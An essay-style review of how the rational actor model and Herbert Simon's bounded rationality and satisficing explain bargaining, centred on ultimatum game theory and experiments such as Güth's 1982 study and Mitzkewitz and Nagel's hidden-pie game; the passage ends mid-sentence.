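# Bounded Rationality and the Rational Actor Model in Explaining Bargaining

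## Economic man, bounded rationality and the ultimatum game

People bargain when they can all gain from an agreement but must decide how to share the gain. If a seller would accept as little as 4,000 dollars for a car and a buyer would pay up to 5,000, they have 1,000 dollars to divide, and neither gets any of it if the talks fail. Economists have mostly explained such talks with a model in which each side has clear aims, judges the other side correctly and chooses whatever serves those aims best. The main rival account comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people lack the knowledge and computing power to do this and settle for an option that is good enough.

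Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a laboratory game in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. People regularly reject offers. *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes what drives people from how they reason their way to a decision. Someone who turns down a dollar may want something other than money, or may want money but reason badly about how to get it.

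### The assumptions inside economic man

Economic man, or homo economicus, has changed a good deal since John Stuart Mill described him in 1844 as a self-interested agent out to maximise his own utility (roughly, how much he values what he gets). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Frank Knight gave him perfect foresight in 1921, and in the 1940s Paul Samuelson helped to move economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, took the modern version apart into well-defined preferences, unbiased beliefs, optimal choice and self-interest. For a person who bargains, these come to the following:

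- She has consistent preferences. Of any two outcomes she can tell which she likes better, or that she likes them equally, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- She holds sound beliefs, above all about what the other side will do.
- She maximises: given her beliefs, she picks the option that best satisfies her preferences, however hard it is to work out which option that is.
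- She cares only about her own money or goods. This is material self-interest.

The rational actor model combines consistent preferences, sound beliefs and maximisation, but does not specify what people prefer. Homo economicus is the rational actor model plus material self-interest. Thaler's version allows economic man some altruism towards close friends and family, but this hardly matters between anonymous strangers in a laboratory.

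The assumption about beliefs makes bargaining harder to analyse than shopping. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this with Robinson Crusoe in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding work of game theory. Alone on his island, Crusoe controls everything that affects his result except things like the weather, which he can handle with probabilities. A person who trades with others tries to maximise a result that also depends on their choices, while they form expectations about hers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". A bargainer can therefore calculate perfectly and still make a bad offer because she has misjudged the other person.

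### What the utility axioms require

Material self-interest has the weakest claim of the four to be part of rationality, and the mathematics of utility makes this plain. The theory concerns prospects. A prospect is a list of possible consequences with a known probability for each, such as a half chance of 10 dollars and a half chance of nothing. The standard axioms place three conditions on a person's preferences among prospects P, Q and R:

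- Ordering: her preferences are complete (for any P and Q, she likes P at least as well as Q, or Q at least as well as P, or both) and transitive.
- The Archimedean condition: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, there is some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which she is indifferent between having Q for certain and a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise.
- Independence: if she likes P at least as well as Q, she also likes a gamble between P and R at least as well as the same gamble with Q in place of P.

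For anyone who meets all three there is a function u, which attaches a number to each consequence, such that she ranks every prospect by its expected utility

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where consequence x₁ has probability p₁, and so on down the list.

None of these conditions involves money, and a consequence can include what other people receive. In a bargain over 10 dollars, it can be the whole split. Suppose a woman's utility is 5 for an even split, 0 if both people get nothing, and −1 if the other person gets 9 dollars and she gets 1. Her ranking of these outcomes is complete and transitive. As the Archimedean condition requires, she is indifferent between nothing for both and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of the even split and a five-in-six chance of the lopsided one, because 5 × 1/6 − 1 × 5/6 = 0. If she ranks all gambles by expected utility, independence holds too.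 She will turn down the single dollar because doing so maximises her utility. Economists say that such a person has social preferences, meaning preferences that depend on other people's payoffs or intentions as well as her own payoff.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were explicit about this breadth. They let preferences range over imagined future events, so as to make "all logically possible alternatives equally admissible". Selfishness entered their book through a separate assumption. Earlier in the same chapter, they said they would take everyone's aim to be money, so that they could concentrate on one problem and simplify everything else. Van Damme and colleagues point out that in the games that follow, a player's utility is simply his own share of the outcome, which is a much stronger assumption than anything in the theory of individual choice and has no justification in the axioms. They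 hold von Neumann and Morgenstern partly responsible for the common habit of reading the payoffs in a game as cash. Lionel Robbins, whose 1932 essay supplied a standard definition of economics, had already dismissed as absurd the belief that the economist's world contains only egoists.

If a preference can be for anything, one can explain any single rejection after the fact by supposing that the person preferred to reject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern faced a version of this complaint, that utility is an empty definition. They answered that force and mass are also mere definitions until someone builds a theory on them and compares its results with experience. That seems the right standard for social preferences too. Someone who explains a rejection by a taste for fairness should also predict how people with that taste will behave in a different game.

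### Simon's complaint

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described an economic man whose knowledge of his surroundings is at least "impressively clear and voluminous", whose preferences are stable and well organised, and who can calculate which course of action ranks highest. The description does not include selfishness. Simon doubted that people make the calculations the classical rules require. They would have to value every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and either know which outcome each action brings or attach probabilities to them. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He thought human reasoning was at best a crude approximation to the kind of rationality found in game theory. In place of economic man he proposed a "choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability". Bounded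 rationality, as he later named the idea, is choice by people with limited knowledge, attention and computing power, and theorists describe it by the procedures people use. The best known of these is satisficing, in which a person examines options in turn and takes the first that is good enough.

How much the limits matter depends on the problem. Thaler compares tic-tac-toe with chess. A bright six-year-old can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model of perfect play predicts well there, but even grandmasters fall short of perfect chess. The ultimatum game, which takes two moves and one subtraction, is much closer to tic-tac-toe. It therefore seems a poor place to look for failures of computation, although a person can also go wrong in an easy game by mistaking it for one she knows better.

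### The rules and the one-round solution

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Güth and Kocher (2013) state the rules formally in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. The proposer divides a sum of money p (the pie) into x for herself and y for the responder, where neither share is negative and x + y = p. The responder sees the division and accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the proposer gets x and he gets y. If he rejects, both get nothing and the game ends without a counter-offer. Because the pie is fixed, the players can waste money only through a rejection.

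In *Game Theory Refresher*, Niederle (2009) works through the case where the pie is 10 dollars and the proposer makes offers in whole dollars. If both players are homo economicus and each knows this about the other, we can solve the game by starting from the last move. The responder gets y dollars if he accepts an offer of y and 0 if he rejects it, so he accepts any offer from 1 to 10 dollars. If the offer is 0, he gets nothing either way and may accept or reject it.

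The proposer foresees how the responder will choose, so she knows that an offer of 1 will be accepted and leave her with 9, and that any higher offer will leave her with less. If the responder would accept 0, she offers that and keeps everything; otherwise she offers 1. The usual prediction is that she offers the smallest positive amount, which shrinks as the steps get finer. With $10 to divide in steps of 5 cents, she keeps $9.95. Reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction.

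The proposer has to forecast whether the responder will accept her offer, while the responder moves last and has nothing to forecast. A low offer is wise only if her forecast is right. Suppose she cares only about her own expected dollars and is certain that the responder would accept 5. An offer of 1 earns her 9 dollars times the chance that he accepts it, so she does better to offer 5 if she puts that chance below 5/9. A selfish proposer can therefore make a generous offer because she is worried about rejection.

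### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

Backward induction gives a sharp answer, but Nash equilibrium, the most widely used solution concept in game theory, does not. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. A strategy is a complete plan. The proposer's plan is a number from 0 to 10. The responder's plan must state whether he would accept or reject each of the eleven possible offers, so he has 2,048 possible plans.

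Suppose the responder's minimum acceptable offer is 4, meaning that he plans to accept 4 or more and refuse anything lower. The proposer then does best by offering 4, because a higher offer gives money away and a lower one is refused, which earns her nothing. The responder cannot improve on his plan either. When she offers 4, accepting beats rejecting, and his planned answers to the other ten offers do not affect what he receives. The two plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium, with 6 dollars for her and 4 for him. The same argument works for any other number, so every split of the pie is a Nash equilibrium outcome. In another equilibrium, he plans to refuse every offer, she offers 0, and both get nothing.

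| Responder's plan | Proposer's offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Subgame-perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every offer | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Refuse 0, accept the rest | 1 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Refuse anything below 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Refuse anything below 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Refuse every offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Most of these equilibria rest on a threat the responder would not want to carry out. If the proposer ignored the responder's plan and offered 3 dollars, the responder would be choosing between 3 dollars and nothing, and a self-interested man takes the 3 dollars. The German economist Reinhard Selten dealt with such cases in 1965 and 1975 by adding a stricter requirement. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' plans must be best replies to each other in the whole game and in every subgame, which is whatever remains of the game after any sequence of moves,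 including moves that nobody is going to make. In the ultimatum game, each possible offer opens a subgame in which only the responder has a choice. Refusing a positive offer is never a best reply, so only 2 of the responder's 2,048 plans survive, accepting every offer and refusing only an offer of 0. The proposer offers 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

That argument depends on what the responder gains by backing down. Levine (2012), in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, explains that a threat becomes credible when a physical device or pride makes giving in bad enough for the person who made it, since someone who has vowed to fight may feel humiliated by backing down. In the 10-dollar game, if accepting less than 4 dollars would humiliate the responder so much that he would rather both got nothing, his best reply to an offer of 3 is to refuse, and a proposer who knows this offers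 4. That outcome is subgame-perfect. Backward induction works as before, with utilities in place of dollars, which is why Niederle insists that the payoffs in a game are utilities and not sums of money.

A little doubt about the other player's payoffs can have a similar effect. Levine gives an example based on work he did in 1988 with Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and a rival decides whether to fight the entry. Fighting hurts both, so the rival's threat to fight doesn't seem credible. Levine then adds a one percent chance that fighting costs the rival nothing and leaves the firm with a profit, and only the firm knows which case holds. In one equilibrium, the rival fights every entry and the firm stays out in the ordinary case, and each would strictly lose by changing plans. In an ultimatum game, an experimenter can set the dollar payoffs and announce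 them to both players, but can't control what the players care about or what each suspects the other cares about.

When a responder turns down 2 dollars out of 10, the refusal alone does not show which assumption has failed. The responder may want something besides money, or he may want only money and have made a mistake in pursuing it. He cannot be acting on a wrong belief about the proposer's next move, because a single round has no next move. As van Damme and colleagues recall, experimenters at first assumed that players were selfish and tested whether they reasoned by backward induction, and only later studied what motivates them.

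## How satisficing works and what it predicts in bargaining

To judge whether a refusal could come from the way a responder reasons, we need a definite account of how people with limited powers choose. Simon gave one in 1955. He kept the parts that any theory of rational choice needs (options, the outcomes they may lead to, and a payoff for each outcome) and simplified what a person does with them:

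1. She considers only some of the options open to her.
2. She has a rough idea of the outcomes each option might lead to, and need not know their probabilities.
3. She scores an outcome 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The boundary between the two is her aspiration level.
4. She examines options one at a time, and gathers more information only where a satisfactory outcome looks possible.
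5. She takes the first option whose possible outcomes all score 1, and stops looking.
6. Over a series of choices, her aspiration level rises if she finds satisfactory options easily and falls if she finds them hard to come by.

Let S(a) be the set of outcomes that may follow from option a, and V(s) the score of outcome s. The bargainer can take a as soon as she sees that V(s) = 1 for every s in S(a). She does not have to compare a with options she has not looked at, or weigh a small chance of a great success against a large chance of a modest one.

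Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon looked only for a sequence that led to a clearly won position, so he had to examine fewer than 100 in each case.

Simon anticipated the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. He replied that sellers often cannot compare the two, because they must answer each offer before the next one comes. Scoring offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory can also be a fair approximation when extra money matters less and less beyond some point. The reply works well for offers that come in sequence, but it does little to answer the objection when a seller has both prices in front of him.

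The last of the six steps is the least precise, and Simon himself called it vague. But he needed it, because a person whose aspiration is too high might otherwise never choose. If she lowers it far enough, some option becomes satisfactory. She can also keep her aspiration and look for new options, as Simon thought more persistent people do. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) gives the example of a house seller who raises his minimum after several bids fall just short of it. By Simon's wording, his minimum should fall, because he has not yet found a satisfactory bid. Both reactions are plausible, so a theorist has to choose between them before predicting a particular bargain.

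### The house seller's acceptance price

In Simon's own example, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day. If the best offer that day is above it, he sells; if not, he keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best price for each day, which is the amount the seller can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices as well as possible. The seller can find this price by backward induction from the last day, when he will sell for whatever he can get.

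Suppose he has three days, waiting costs him nothing, and each day brings one offer, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. On day three he takes what comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On day two he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half the time he will get more than that, $17,000 on average, and half the time he will wait and expect $15,000, so at the start of day two his prospects are worth $16,000. That is his acceptance price for day one. He takes $18,000, refuses $12,000 and $14,000, and does not mind either way about $16,000. Over the three days he can expect

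¼ × $18,000 + ¾ × $16,000 = $16,500.

This seller knows the probability of every offer on every day. Simon also described a seller who lacks that knowledge and uses "a more bumbling kind of rationality". He sets a deadline by which he is sure he can sell at some price. He starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers and adjusts his price until he sells. If he starts at $19,000 and drops to $17,000 on the second day, he cannot sell on day one, sells on day two only if the offer is $18,000, and otherwise takes what he gets on day three.

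| Rule for the first two days | Expected price |
|---|---|
| Take any offer | $15,000 |
| Hold out for $19,000, then $17,000 | $15,750 |
| Hold out for $15,000 on both days | $16,500 |
| Set the best price each day | $16,500 |

The man who starts too high loses $750 compared with the best rule, less than 5 percent of the price. A seller who holds out for $15,000 on both days loses nothing, but he would need luck or good information to choose that figure. Simon likewise said that aiming for a minimum can stand in for maximising if the person sets the minimum reasonably.

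### The right answer and a sensible way of looking for it

The sellers illustrate Simon's distinction, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, between two meanings of "rational". Economists usually mean substantive rationality. An action is substantively rational if it serves the person's goals as well as the circumstances allow. If someone wants the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, there is one right answer, however she arrives at it. Psychologists usually mean procedural rationality. An action is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

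A decision can be procedurally rational without being substantively rational when the right answer is out of reach. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities could in principle list every route, but the list soon grows too long for any computer. He can still search for a good route sensibly or foolishly. The bumbling seller misses the substantively rational price but may still be procedurally rational.

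A responder who turns down 2 dollars is harder to interpret. Simon remarked that you can easily predict which coin someone will take if offered a quarter or a dime, but you learn little about how she thinks. The choice between 2 dollars and nothing looks just as easy, but people do make mistakes in easy tasks. Simon described experiments in which people guessed the next symbol in a random sequence of 70 percent X's and 30 percent O's. Always guessing X would have been right 70 percent of the time. People instead looked for patterns, guessed X about as often as it came up, and were right about 58 percent of the time. They were applying a habit that works well in most of life to a sequence that had no patterns.

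### How two sets of aspirations meet

In a bargain, each side's aspirations can respond to what the other side does. Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker built their 1960 account of bargaining around this idea. In their theory, bargainers come to expect more when the other side concedes easily and less when it resists, so a tough opening should win better terms. They studied bilateral monopoly, in which a single buyer and a single seller have to agree on both a price and a quantity. The agreement determines how much the two earn together and how they divide it.

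Brooks's master's thesis, *The Effects of Differential Utility Value Knowledge on Both Joint Payoff*, summarises Siegel and Fouraker's comparison of three conditions. In some pairs, both bargainers knew what every agreement was worth to each side. In others only one of them knew, and in the rest each knew only his own payoffs. The fully informed pairs opened more modestly, earned more together and split the proceeds equally more often. Siegel and Fouraker attributed this to realistic expectations, but Brooks points out that they assumed those expectations and never measured them. Fully informed bargainers may also have split equally because they could see what an equal split was and thought it fair, in which case the information would have changed what they wanted rather than how much they hoped to get.

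Higher goals did not reliably lead to higher earnings. Brooks reports a 1972 finding by Kahn and Kohls that pairs without full information set higher initial goals, opened with higher bids, tried more deceptions and took longer than fully informed pairs, but did not earn significantly more.

Siegel and Fouraker also reported that bargainers who knew only their own payoffs tended towards the quantity at which neither could gain without a loss to the other. *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making*, a later critique in *Management Science*, argues that this prediction makes sense only if both sides know both sets of payoffs, and that artifacts in the results severely limit how far they generalise. The simpler idea that a bargainer reacts to the pattern of the other side's concessions has better support. *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in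 Bargaining* reports an experiment in which people made larger initial concessions to an opponent whose early concessions shrank from one to the next than to one whose concessions stayed the same or grew. Shrinking concessions could lower a bargainer's aspirations, but they could also lead a rational bargainer to conclude that the opponent is near his limit, so the result fits the rational actor model as well.

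Tietz and Weber's 1972 theory of aspiration balancing predicts more definitely where the two sides end up. According to *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004), each bargainer has a series of aspiration levels, and the opening demands add up to more than the amount at stake. The bargainers then step down one level at a time, together or in turn, until the demands no longer exceed that amount. The theory predicts that they will reach this point after making the same number of concessions. Suppose 10 dollars are at stake, and one bargainer's levels are 9, 7 and 6 dollars while the other's are 8, 5 and 4. The demands add up to 17 at first, then 12, then 10, so they settle at 6 and 4. Both have conceded twice, although the first gave up 3 dollars and the second gave up 4.

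Because the two sides match steps rather than dollars, the spacing of the levels determines who does well. To predict the split, an experimenter has to know both sides' levels before the bargaining starts. Tietz and Weber at least asked for acceptance thresholds by questionnaire in a series of bargaining experiments called KRESKO.

### Güth and Kliemt's responder and proposer

Players in a one-round ultimatum game cannot lower their aspirations step by step, so Güth and Kliemt give the responder a single threshold, y*, which is at most half the pie. He accepts half without complaint, accepts an offer between y* and half grudgingly, and rejects anything below y*. Simon's two-valued score cannot distinguish grudging from willing acceptance, but in a 1953 draft he used three grades for the price of the house: very satisfactory, acceptable and unsatisfactory. Güth and Kliemt expect y* to differ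 from person to person and think nothing general can be said about its size.

They describe the proposer as asking herself a short series of questions. With $9 to divide, she might reason that she wants a large share but needs the responder to agree. An offer below half may upset him, while half is safe and lets her think well of herself. She cannot know how much less than half he would accept, but a third comes readily to mind, so she guesses that he will refuse if she keeps more than twice what she gives him. She then either offers $4.50 or takes the risk and offers $3.

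A proposer who wants to save effort can stop thinking as soon as she sees that offering half is safe. An equal offer may therefore result from brief thinking, generosity, or a selfish proposer's fear of rejection, and we can't tell which from the offer alone. Güth and Kliemt claim only that their sequence is plausible, and they admit that theories of how people form aspirations are underdeveloped even for games this simple.

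### A pie of hidden size

Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel tested a more exact model in a 1993 study, reprinted in Mitzkewitz's *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* (2018). They recruited 160 people at the University of Bonn and hid the size of the pie from the responders. A die roll set the pie at 1 to 6 units of money, which could be divided in steps of 0.5. Before each roll, the proposer wrote down a proposal for every possible pie, and the responder wrote down which proposals to accept. Participants played eight rounds, each with a new opponent.

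Half of them played an offer game, in which the responder saw only the amount he would get. Mitzkewitz and Nagel supposed that the proposer thinks in three steps:

1. She settles on the least she will be content with, usually half the pie, and guesses the lowest offer the responder will accept.
2. She works out which offer earns her the most if her guess is right.
3. Where that offer would leave her with less than she is content with, she offers less, so that she would keep her minimum if he accepted.

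If the proposer guesses that the responder will accept 2 or more, her best reply is to offer 2 whenever that leaves her at least half the pie. With pies of 1, 2 and 3 it does not, so she offers half. The model then predicts the most common offer for every pie, unlike the two obvious rival models.

| Size of the pie | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
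| Equilibrium for selfish players | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three-step model with a guess of 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Most common offer | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The guess of 2 is reasonable because the average pie is 3.5 and half of that is 1.75, so a responder who cannot see the pie may well insist on 1.5 or 2. Ten of the 40 responders in the offer game wrote on their explanation sheets that they had calculated half the expected pie. This is useful evidence because it does not require inferring their reasoning from their decisions.

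The other half of the subjects played a demand game, in which the responder saw only how much the proposer wanted to keep. Because no pie was larger than 6, a demand above 3 had to leave the responder with less than half, but he could not be sure of this if the demand was 3 or less. A proposer who expects the responder to refuse only when he is sure should demand all of a pie of up to 3, and 3 from any larger pie. The most common demands for pies of 1 to 6 were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, as the model implies. Proposers asked for the entire pie in 30 percent of their choices, compared with 0.9 percent in the offer game. If they strongly disliked getting more than the responder, they would have avoided this in both games.

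Mitzkewitz and Nagel also counted how many complete strategies each theory captured. If up to two of the six choices can be off by half a unit, the three-step model accounts for 46 percent of strategies in the offer game, equal and near-equal splits for 31 percent, and the selfish equilibrium for 13 percent. In the demand game the figures are 40, 18 and 11 percent. The experimenters seem to have chosen which of the proposer's guesses to count after seeing what proposers did, and more than half of all strategies matched none of the theories exactly. But even with that leeway, the model covers only around one percent of the strategies a proposer could sensibly have chosen, so few strategies would match it by chance.

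Reinhard Selten and Nagel return to the experiment in the article by van Damme and colleagues. They stress that the three-step model sketches how people reason, needs no utility function, and does not require the two players' beliefs to agree. They are right, but the second step is still maximisation based on a guess, and the proposer's insistence on half looks like an assumption about what she wants. With a pie of 3, a proposer who is sure that the responder will refuse less than 2 could offer 2 and keep 1. According to the model, she offers 1.5 and, by her own guess, gets nothing. Of 320 choices for that pie, 133 were offers of 1.5 and only 20 were offers of 2. We can't infer the proposer's motive from these numbers, because a selfish proposer who was unsure of the threshold might also have preferred 1.5 if she thought it at least two thirds as likely to succeed as 2. But if she was as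 sure as the model assumes, she gave up money to avoid a poor share, much as a responder does when he rejects an offer.

### Why a satisficer should accept a low offer

The responder in the ordinary ultimatum game is a harder case for satisficing, because he has nothing to search for. Suppose he aspires to 4 dollars out of 10, and the proposer offers 2. Accepting brings him 2 dollars and rejecting brings him nothing. Both fall short of his aspiration and score 0, so Simon's stopping rule selects neither. He could respond by looking for other options. When Simon gave students and friends a problem with one very risky option, they were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. A responder may likewise want to make a counter-offer, but the rules forbid it.

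So he can only lower his aspiration. At 3 dollars, both options are still unsatisfactory. At 2 dollars, accepting becomes satisfactory and rejecting does not, so he accepts. He would accept any positive offer, because his falling aspiration reaches the offer before it reaches zero.

The house seller behaves in the same way on his last day, because his acceptance price is the value of waiting for another offer, and no more offers will come. A responder in a one-round game is in the same position from the start. If he wants only money and adjusts his aspiration as Simon described, he ends up accepting every positive offer, exactly as homo economicus does. Without a further assumption, satisficing therefore fails to explain the most striking result in the ultimatum game, which is that responders reject some positive offers.

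The smallest addition is to assume that the responder's aspiration stays fixed, perhaps because he cannot lower it in the minute or so he has to decide. This does not quite explain why he rejects a low offer, because if his aspiration stays at 4 dollars, both options remain unsatisfactory and he has no more reason to reject than to accept. Güth and Kliemt avoid this problem by stipulating that an offer below y* triggers rejection, and their proposer worries about the responder's "retributive response". The responder then rejects because he wants to retaliate, and the threshold only marks the offer below which he does so.

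There is some evidence that thresholds move from one round to the next, even if they hold firm within a round. In Mitzkewitz and Nagel's offer game, 43 percent of responders who had just rejected an offer were willing to accept more of the possible offers in the next round, and 4 percent were willing to accept fewer. Among those who had just accepted an offer, 8 percent were willing to accept more and 12 percent fewer. Both shifts are in the direction Simon's rule implies. But the responders who had just rejected an offer were probably more demanding to begin with, so they had more room to lower their thresholds.

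A second goal gives the responder a positive reason to reject, and Simon's model allows for one. In his model, a person may judge an outcome by several criteria, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, and find it satisfactory only if it meets her minimum on each. Suppose the responder wants at least 4 dollars and also wants not to put up with an insulting offer. Accepting 2 dollars would meet neither goal, while rejecting it would fail only on money. Since neither choice meets both goals, he must compromise, and his decision depends on which goal he gives up first. If he lowers his demand for money to zero before he gives up on decent treatment, he rejects. If he gives up on decent treatment first, he accepts once his demand for money has fallen to 2 dollars.

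Güth and Kliemt suggest that people may relax their aspirations in a fixed order of priority, which would make this a real prediction. The prediction may be too strong, though, because someone who always gives way on money first would refuse an insulting share of any sum, however large. Güth and Kliemt themselves remark that a responder may be more willing to reject an offer when the pie is small, because showing his anger then costs him little. Such a responder trades money off against anger, as a utility maximiser would, and a strict order of priority rules out such trades. However the responder weighs it, the wish for decent treatment is a social preference, so a satisficing theory that relies on it has to attribute rejections partly to people's aims.

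In the article by van Damme and colleagues, Kliemt argues that a responder may reject an offer because he is following a rule or is indignant, without considering the consequences. That would be a problem for satisficing as well as maximising, because Simon's chooser still picks options by their outcomes.

The remaining possibility is that the responder rejects out of a habit of holding out for a better offer, which would be an error in his reasoning. Outside the laboratory, people who refuse a poor offer often get a better one. In the example above, the house seller is right to refuse $14,000 when he has two days left. A responder who follows the same habit in a one-round game acts as though another offer were coming. The habit is sensible in general but costs him 2 dollars here, much as looking for patterns led people to guess wrong more often in the experiment with X's and O's. He should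 stop rejecting once he understands that no other offer will come, which distinguishes him from a responder who minds how the proposer treats him and so has no reason to stop.

### Measuring aspirations apart from choices

All of these accounts are open to the objection that they explain nothing, which von Neumann and Morgenstern also had to answer about utility. If we infer a person's aspiration from his choice, we have only redescribed his behaviour. Güth and Kliemt raise this objection against economists who explain equal splits by inequality aversion without independent evidence that people are averse to inequality. They compare this to explaining opium smokers' sleepiness by opium's power to cause sleep, but the objection applies equally to their own y*.

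Some experimenters have therefore asked people for their aspirations directly. In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) had sellers in a two-firm market choose how much to sell, state the profit they were aiming for and predict what their rival would do. When the three were inconsistent, the seller had to revise them, and the experimenters could see which one changed. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016) paid people to form aspirations in an experiment on risky choices, so they could test for satisficing instead of assuming it. Both methods would also work in an ultimatum game, though neither experiment was one.

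Experimenters studying responders would do well to ask for both a minimum goal and a higher aspiration. Thompson, in *The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success*, gave negotiators both. Among those who reached identical settlements, people with lower aspirations felt more successful, and aspirations influenced these feelings more than minimum goals did. So a responder may accept 3 dollars because it meets his minimum and still be disappointed because he had hoped for 5. Simon's single boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes does not distinguish the minimum from the aspiration.

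People asked to report on their thinking may distort it. Güth and Kliemt suggest putting two people in each role and recording what they say to each other, which would show whether responders talk about the inequality, getting back at the proposer or something else. It would also help to ask responders, before they see any offer, how much money would content them. If those who name 4 dollars then refuse 3, and those who name 2 dollars accept 3, their aspirations have predicted their decisions. If a responder names 2 dollars and then refuses 2 dollars out of 10, his money aspiration cannot be the reason.

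## What people do in one-shot ultimatum experiments

When Werner Güth planned the first ultimatum experiment in the late 1970s, players in many bargaining experiments sat face to face and talked freely. In such a session, a player may accept a poor share because she finds the other person attractive, already knows him or trusts him to be reasonable. Güth and Kocher recall that Güth wanted to keep these influences out as far as he could, and that he started with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer because it was the simplest model of bargaining. He had a grant of 1,000 German marks, and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, helped him run the sessions.

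### The 1982 experiment

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 pairs divide sums of 4 to 10 marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, summarise the results. Proposers offered 37 percent of the sum on average, seven of the 21 offered exactly half, and nobody offered 1 mark or less. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers.

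Responders refused two offers in the first session and five in a later one. With so few pairs, the increase could easily be chance. But proposers had moved slightly towards the selfish prediction, and responders showed no sign of becoming willing to accept less. The three experimenters concluded, as quoted by van Damme and colleagues, that "subjects do not hesitate to punish" an opponent who asks for too much.

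Many economists saw no need to test their theories in a laboratory. Ken Binmore and two colleagues repeated the one-round game and got similar results. The editor of the *American Economic Review*, who was hostile to experiments, published a much shortened version of their 1985 paper, with the replication in a footnote.

### The game with black and white chips

The 1982 paper contains a second game, which later writers rarely mention. The first player sorts five black chips and nine white chips into two piles, the second player chooses one, and the first player gets the other. Every chip is worth 2 to the first player, but only the black chips are worth 2 to the second player, and the white chips are worth 1.

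Suppose both care only about their own payoffs. The 14 chips together are worth 19 to her, so however he sorts them, one pile is worth at least 10 to her and the other at most 9. She takes the pile worth more to her, so he wants it to contain as few chips as possible. Five black chips are worth 10 to her, while four chips of any colour are worth at most 8, so he puts all the black chips in one pile and all the white chips in the other. She takes the black chips and gets 10, and he gets 18.

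If she resents this, she can take the white chips instead, which leaves her with 9 and him with 10. She gives up 1 to cost him 8. That is cheaper than refusing 2 dollars out of 10 in the ultimatum game, where the responder gives up 2 to cost the proposer 8.

Even so, van Damme and colleagues report that the selfish prediction did much better in the chip game than in the ultimatum game. They offer two reasons. A lopsided offer in the ultimatum game is obviously unfair, whereas in the chip game people have to calculate to see who is doing well. People also know the chip game's procedure from ordinary life, where one person divides and the other chooses, and may be more willing to accept the result. Güth and his co-authors thought that such differences might also explain why behaviour stayed closer to the selfish prediction in some of Fouraker and Siegel's earlier experimental markets, where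 one player named a price and the other replied with a quantity.

The calculation is not trivial. To give both players 12, the first player has to put four black and four white chips in one pile. Even that division is inefficient, because five black and two white chips are also worth 12 to the second player and would leave him with 14. A second player who compares only what the two piles are worth to herself will take the black chips without noticing that he gets 18. If she also worked out his payoff, and minded it, she might punish him. So in this game, limited reasoning could make people behave more like homo economicus than better reasoning would.

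The two games also differ in how much the selfish solution gives the second player. In the chip game, it gives 10 out of 28, or 36 percent, which is almost the same share as the average offer in the first ultimatum session. Responders often accept such a share even when they can see exactly what it is. The selfish prediction may therefore have done better in the chip game because it gave the second player a larger share. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the shares the same and vary only how hard they are to see.

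Experiments that hide the size of the pie from responders, such as the one by Mitzkewitz and Nagel, support the idea that people must notice unfairness before they react to it. In *Anomalies*, their review of research on the game, Camerer and Thaler (1995) likewise conclude that responders reject offers only if they know they are a small share of the pie.

### Typical offers and refusals

Proposers in later experiments have mostly been more generous than those of 1982. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the pie on average, and an equal split is the most common offer. Responders almost always accept offers of this size. They accept smaller offers less often, and below 20 percent the acceptance rate soon approaches zero. A 2004 meta-analysis of 37 studies by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues, cited in Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game*, found that proposers offered around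 40 percent.

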